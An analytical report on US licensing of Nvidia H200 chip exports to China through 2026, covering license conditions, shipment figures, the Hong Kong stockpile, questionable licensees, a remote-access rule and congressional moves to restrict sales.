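### What became of the know-your-customer terms

Commerce had cleared ByteDance and other companies by May, so Nvidia's dispute over its license conditions, which Freifeld had reported in February, must have ended or at least stopped blocking approval. It is not publicly known how. Officials may have softened or replaced the know-your-customer condition, or Nvidia may have accepted the original wording. Neither Commerce nor Nvidia has published the final terms.

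There are few signs that officials softened the terms. In early March, after Nvidia had received its first license, Hawkins and King still listed "rigorous" checks by Chinese customers among the requirements Nvidia disliked. Reuters was still reporting disagreements over the American terms in late April, five weeks after Huang began talking about licenses.

In July, Kessler told Congress that one license condition required Chinese buyers to submit to inspections, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The January rule requires exporters to describe a customer's security but does not mention inspections of the customer, so officials appear to have added this requirement to the licenses. Kessler did not say whether any inspections had taken place.

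Selling through distributors may have changed who was responsible for screening. If ByteDance bought its chips from Lenovo, Lenovo would stand between Nvidia and the people using them. Lenovo might have agreed to do some of the checks, but it would be able to see no more of ByteDance's cloud accounts than Nvidia could.

The condition could also have become easier to meet without being rewritten. The January rule requires customers to keep out companies on the Entity List and military users generally. In June, Reuters reported that Commerce had held off adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies to the list, though officials had flagged them as security risks. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the administration was trying to avoid more tension with Beijing. Meeks complained in July that Commerce had not added a Chinese company since October, the longest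 gap in more than a decade.

A cloud provider can check a customer's name against a list much more easily than it can judge whether an unlisted company works for the military. If Commerce leaves risky companies off the list, a provider that screens diligently could still accept them as customers.

### Kessler's testimony in July

On 14 July, Reuters' *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show* identified three more licensed companies, citing documents and two sources. The server maker Maginfra and a unit of the telecommunications company ZTE could buy H200s, and a subsidiary of the cloud company Kingsoft could use AMD's equivalent. Some Chinese cloud companies had begun telling clients that they might soon have H200s, which suggested that Beijing's import reviews were progressing.

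Kessler appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee the same day. He did not mention the H200 in his prepared statement (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He requested $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and 65 enforcement officials stationed abroad instead of 25. Those officials could help inspect Chinese buyers, but Kessler did not say how many he would assign to that work.

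Bill Huizenga, the Republican who had chaired the February hearing, pressed Kessler about the more powerful Blackwell chips. On 31 May, BIS had issued guidance about a possible loophole that may have let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries obtain them. Huizenga objected that the guidance let companies keep the chips. Kessler replied that companies without the necessary licenses should report their own violations, an answer Huizenga called "unacceptable". A company that could use Blackwells abroad also had less need to buy the H200, an older chip, under two governments' conditions.

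Kessler confirmed that H200 shipments to China had begun. He gave no public figure for the number of chips shipped, but described the total for mainland China and Hong Kong as a "very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of the applications and their status. Kessler said that BIS had screened the buyers and refused some purchase orders, and he did not rule out approving more.

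FDD analyst Jack Burnham objected that even small shipments could help the Chinese military and give China time to develop its own chips. His argument is more convincing against the licensed total than against the deliveries Kessler described, because a "trivial" number of H200s would not much help a country whose own chipmakers were expected to produce the equivalent of 390,000 that year.

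## August to December 2026: limited deliveries and Nvidia's halt

In mid-July, Kessler had told Congress that only a trivial number of H200s had gone to mainland China and Hong Kong. Beijing then let China's largest internet companies import about 10,000 each, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

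### About 10,000 chips per company

The Financial Times reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, citing two people familiar with the matter. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* relays the report and adds that Lenovo and other Nvidia partners had just told Chinese customers they could resume ordering. At the reported price of $27,000 each, the 20,000 chips would have cost about $540 million. ByteDance had received no more than about 5 percent of the 200,000-plus chips it had wanted.

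China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approved each purchase separately. It had still been working out its conditions in January. Regulators also wanted companies to keep most of the chips Washington had licensed to them off the mainland, and directed them to Hong Kong. The Financial Times reported that each company was licensed to buy up to 100,000 chips, although Reuters' sources had given a cap of 75,000 in May. Washington may have raised the cap, or the sources may have counted differently.

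Hong Kong was one of the few places that could satisfy both governments. American export rules treat it as part of China, so H200 sales there avoided the presumption of denial that a Chinese company still faced if it wanted the chips for a data center in Malaysia. Chinese customs treats Hong Kong as a separate territory, so chips stored there have not entered the mainland. A company could in principle run H200s in Hong Kong and use them from Beijing over a network.

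Tom's Hardware points out that Hong Kong cannot power that many chips. Running 75,000 H200s takes a data center of roughly 100 megawatts, so if ten companies each kept 90,000 in Hong Kong, they would need about 1,200 megawatts. Beijing's instruction therefore probably meant that most of the chips would sit in storage, at least for a while.

In its August results, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter, plus or minus 2 percent, and again assumed no data-center computing revenue from China, although it was already shipping H200s there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, thought the deliveries had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had cornered the market, but prices on the unofficial market two months later suggest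 otherwise.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

In early November, Reuters cited two people as saying that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter the mainland (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). One person said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months. Three people said that small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes. Beijing had not approved large imports. Nvidia, the Chinese authorities and the Hong Kong government did not respond to Reuters' questions.

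The number is believable because Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and the Financial Times reported in August that it was holding around 500,000 built largely for Chinese customers.

It is harder to explain why the chips were in Hong Kong. Kessler's "trivial" total in July had included Hong Kong, so nearly all of the 600,000 chips must have arrived in the following 16 weeks. Under the January rule, Nvidia would first have had to bring them to the United States for testing and pay the 25 percent tariff, which it could not reclaim. At $27,000 per chip, the tariff would be about $4 billion, though customs officers may have valued the chips at less than the selling price. Nvidia would have paid this knowing that Beijing might never let the chips in. Reuters did not report who owned the chips or how they had reached Hong Kong.

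Chinese buyers were evidently willing to pay several times Nvidia's price while hundreds of thousands of H200s sat just across the border, so weak demand does not explain the stockpile. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. In January, Nvidia had planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for the eight-chip module in such a server. The server's other parts cost far less than the 4.5 million yuan difference.

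These prices also made the license conditions more important. A licensed company that bought H200s at Nvidia's price could make millions of yuan by reselling a single server to a buyer the US government had not approved. The potential profit had been much smaller in January, when grey-market dealers were charging only about 17 percent more than Nvidia.

Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with American export limits. The order's list price was more than $35 billion, over three times what the 400,000 H200s that Beijing conditionally approved in January would have cost. So Chinese companies were still willing to place very large orders with Nvidia for chips without the H200's license terms. It is less clear whether they would receive the cards,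 since Beijing had banned imports of a similar one, the RTX 6000D, in 2025.

### Licensed companies with empty offices

On 7 November, The New York Times reported that New Matrix, a company founded 17 months earlier and one of those Washington had licensed to handle H200s, was hard to find. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Kalley Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish translation of the article, describes its registered address as an empty gray shell in an industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing, with wires hanging from the ceiling where the lights should have been. The building's directory did not list the company. Earlier in the year, after a national security review by the Commerce Department, the administration had allowed New Matrix to build H200s into AI computers.

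Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, reports that two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the corporate records of companies connected to Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm that Commerce put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. That is their opinion, not a US government finding. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

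In September, The New York Times found an apparently unused office at another licensed company, the server maker Maginfra. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a much larger server maker on the Entity List. The newspaper also reported that other licensed companies, including Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, had ownership ties to suppliers of the Chinese military.

The January rule may not have barred any of these companies. It excludes military users and companies on the Entity List, but not companies that merely share owners with a listed one. The affiliates rule that Washington suspended in the October 2025 truce covered companies at least half owned by listed ones. Even that rule might not have covered New Matrix, because the newspaper found that it shared people with Wise Road's companies but did not report that Wise Road owned half of it. BIS could have followed its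 own rule and still licensed the kind of company the Entity List is meant to exclude.

The know-your-customer condition that Nvidia disputed in February concerns who uses the chips once they are running in a data center. New Matrix and Maginfra handle the chips earlier, when they assemble the servers, so the condition would not have helped much to keep finished servers from going to someone other than the approved customer. The rule does require the exporter to describe the physical security at the recipient's site, which is hard to do for an empty building.

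The empty office is a good reason to ask questions, but it is not evidence that any H200s were diverted. A company's registered address need not be its factory, and New Matrix may have planned to assemble the servers elsewhere. According to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026), an automated news summary, the reporting gives no number of chips for New Matrix.

A site visit would have been enough to raise those questions. In March, Senators Banks and Warren had asked BIS to check end users in person before it reauthorized any license, and Kessler said in July that Chinese buyers had to allow inspections. It is not publicly known whether this requirement covers companies that only assemble servers, or whether American officials ever visited either address.

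A BIS spokesman told The New York Times that the bureau carefully reviews all applications for national security risks. He added that it had imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. More officers could help with inspections, but neither figure explains how New Matrix passed its review.

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, repeated the company's January argument that the Chinese military had no reason to depend on American technology. He also said that China had strictly limited H200 imports. Those limits were real, and they restricted how many chips anyone could divert. But this means that Beijing's import policy was preventing much of the diversion that Washington had designed its conditions to prevent. If Beijing had admitted the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the quality of American vetting would have mattered far more.

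By then Washington had cleared roughly two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle H200s, according to people familiar with the approvals. Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business each had permission for tens of thousands of chips but had not yet received that many. BIS had approved only 4,000 for BYD in May, so either it had since raised the number or the newspaper's description was imprecise.

### Pressure to approve exports faster

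On 19 November, The Information reported that Kessler had pushed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, sometimes over other departments' objections. Stanciuc relayed the report for The Next Web without independently verifying it and quoted no response from BIS or Kessler.

Clinton's 1995 order allows a license to be approved over an objection and gives the other departments a right to appeal. Officials followed that procedure if State or Defense formally objected, lost and chose not to appeal. But if Kessler's staff issued licenses before the other departments could appeal, those departments lost their only real means of influence. Stanciuc's account does not establish which happened or identify the departments that objected.

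In February, the State Department used the interagency review to ask for tougher conditions. If Commerce later stopped waiting for the other departments to agree, the licenses may have lacked safeguards that those departments considered necessary. But the departments might also have objected to particular buyers, or to any sales at all, and better conditions would not have resolved those objections.

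The dates give little support for connecting this report with the empty offices and concluding that BIS approved New Matrix in haste. The New York Times wrote that New Matrix got its approval earlier in the year, whereas The Information described pressure in "recent months". Reuters had also identified Maginfra as a licensed company by 14 July. The two investigations still weaken the bureau's assurance that it reviews every application carefully, because one found licensees that should have prompted more checks and the other found a reason why staff might not have made them.

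### Nvidia stops shipping

Nvidia announced its third-quarter results on 17 November. Huang had resigned the week before, and Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that licensed Hopper sales to China had come to $2.4 billion for the quarter (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" such products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

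The $2.4 billion in sales was slightly more than the $2.16 billion margin of error in Nvidia's August forecast, which had assumed no such sales. If customs valued the chips at their selling price, the US government would have collected about $600 million in tariffs on them. Sales that quarter were close to the annual rate of $10 billion that Bloomberg Intelligence had thought possible for the H200.

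Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, emphasizes that Nvidia still had US permission. A US ban is therefore an unlikely reason for the halt, but several others are possible. Nvidia already had 600,000 chips in Hong Kong and had no need to send more until Beijing admitted those. Beijing might also have told buyers to stop buying, or Nvidia might have decided the sales were no longer worth the political trouble.

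Nvidia's new board chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Stanciuc reports that the board had also set up a national security committee. The remark and the committee suggest that Nvidia's directors were paying more attention to Washington's concerns, but Jones's remark is too general to explain the halt.

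The new information was Kress's statement about shipments. The forecast alone would not have been strong evidence that sales had ended, because Nvidia had also excluded Chinese data-center sales from its August forecast and then sold $2.4 billion worth.

### Do the figures fit together?

Nvidia has not said how many chips it sold. Dividing its revenue by the reported price gives a rough number:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 per chip ≈ 89,000 chips

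The table compares this with the other reported figures. Reuters did not say how many companies it meant by "several", so the second row uses an assumed range of four to seven.

| | Chips | Value at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August | about 20,000 | $0.5 billion |
| Delivered to "several" companies by early November | 40,000 to 70,000 | $1.1 to $1.9 billion |
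| Sold by Nvidia, quarter to 25 October | about 89,000 | $2.4 billion |
| Stored in Hong Kong, early November | about 600,000 | $16.2 billion |

Two things could explain why the sales are somewhat larger than the known deliveries. Reuters counted only major internet companies, while Washington had licensed about two dozen firms. Some customers may also have bought chips and left them in Hong Kong, as Beijing wanted. Nvidia normally groups Hong Kong with China in its accounts, so it could count those purchases as sales to China even if the chips never crossed the border.

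The price is also uncertain. ByteDance had reportedly expected to pay about $20,000 per chip for its preliminary order. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 120,000 chips. If Nvidia had raised the price to $40,000 because H200s were scarce, it would buy only 60,000. Kress also referred to "Hopper data center products", which could include other Hopper chips or equipment sold with them.

The stockpile cannot consist mainly of chips that Nvidia had already booked as sales, because those sales would have brought in about $16 billion. Earlier sales were also too small to explain it. AiSeek reports that H200 shipments to China-based customers were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in July. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so those shipments were worth less than $962 million, or fewer than 36,000 chips. Even if every H200 that Nvidia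 sold in the two quarters had stayed in Hong Kong, about 475,000 of the chips there would still have been unsold.

That is close to the 500,000 the Financial Times said Nvidia held in August. The simplest reading is that customers had taken ownership of only a small part of the stockpile. They could have paid deposits on the rest without adding to Nvidia's revenue.

The public figures are compatible, but they cannot be reconciled exactly unless someone publishes the number of chips Nvidia sold, the price it charged and the owner of the chips in Hong Kong. Even then, the figures would not show whether 600,000 chips passed through an American laboratory and American customs between July and November.

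### The November rule on remote access

On 16 November, the day before Kress's statement, the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia's chips. Many of these companies rented computing power in other countries, where data centers could legally install Blackwell chips that Nvidia could not sell to China. The Information had reported in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that the rule would stop Chinese AI firms from doing this.

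The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November. Parekh (2026) describes it in the newsletter post *AI* as a license requirement for data centers in Malaysia and four other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in its November 2026 note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, that the rule covers advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

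The H200 licenses and the new November rule both restrict remote access. The license terms let approved companies in China have the chips, provided they keep military and blacklisted users from using them. The November rule concerns chips outside China and restricts Chinese companies whether or not they have any connection to the military. It therefore comes closer to the goal that McGuire attributes to the original controls, which was to limit China's computing power as a whole.

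A Wall Street Journal article that weekend had called the Malaysian data centers a back door. Parekh objects to the term, arguing that the US government knowingly chose a system that allowed the data centers, and for good reasons. That is a fair point about their legality, but he doesn't answer the objection that the system undercut the export controls, since a Chinese lab can train the same model on a chip it rents in Malaysia as on one it owns in China.

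The rule could matter more to some companies than the H200 licenses did. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI lab Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

The rule could also make the H200 more attractive. Chinese companies that could no longer rent Blackwells abroad would have more reason to press Beijing to allow H200 imports, and Beijing would have to weigh the needs of its AI developers against its support for Chinese chipmakers. The rule does not obviously explain Nvidia's halt, since it should have increased Chinese demand for the H200.

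### The defense bill

Congress was meanwhile trying to put limits on chip sales into the defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures aimed at China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covers the Chinese government's objection. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

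Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three export control bills to the defense bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval they needed. The most important of the three bills is the AI Overwatch Act, which Mast had introduced in the House a year earlier and Banks championed in the Senate.

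The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Trump had already ruled out Blackwell sales to China in November 2025, so the immediate effect would be to stop him from reversing that decision. Without the act, the White House's plan to keep Chinese buyers about 18 months behind would eventually allow Blackwell sales. If Trump signed the act in December 2026, the ban would last until at least June 2028.

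The administration had not asked for new limits. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that Nvidia's chip exports needed no further restrictions. On 3 December, The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval before moving ahead with the stricter controls. To veto the chip provisions, he would have to reject the entire annual defense bill.

As of 4 December, Washington still considered H200 exports case by case, and congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defense bill. The version of the AI Overwatch Act that Mast's committee approved in January would have canceled existing H200 licenses and given Congress 30 days to review new ones. If the final defense bill keeps those provisions, Nvidia and its distributors will have to apply again before they can resume shipments, even if Beijing lets the chips in.
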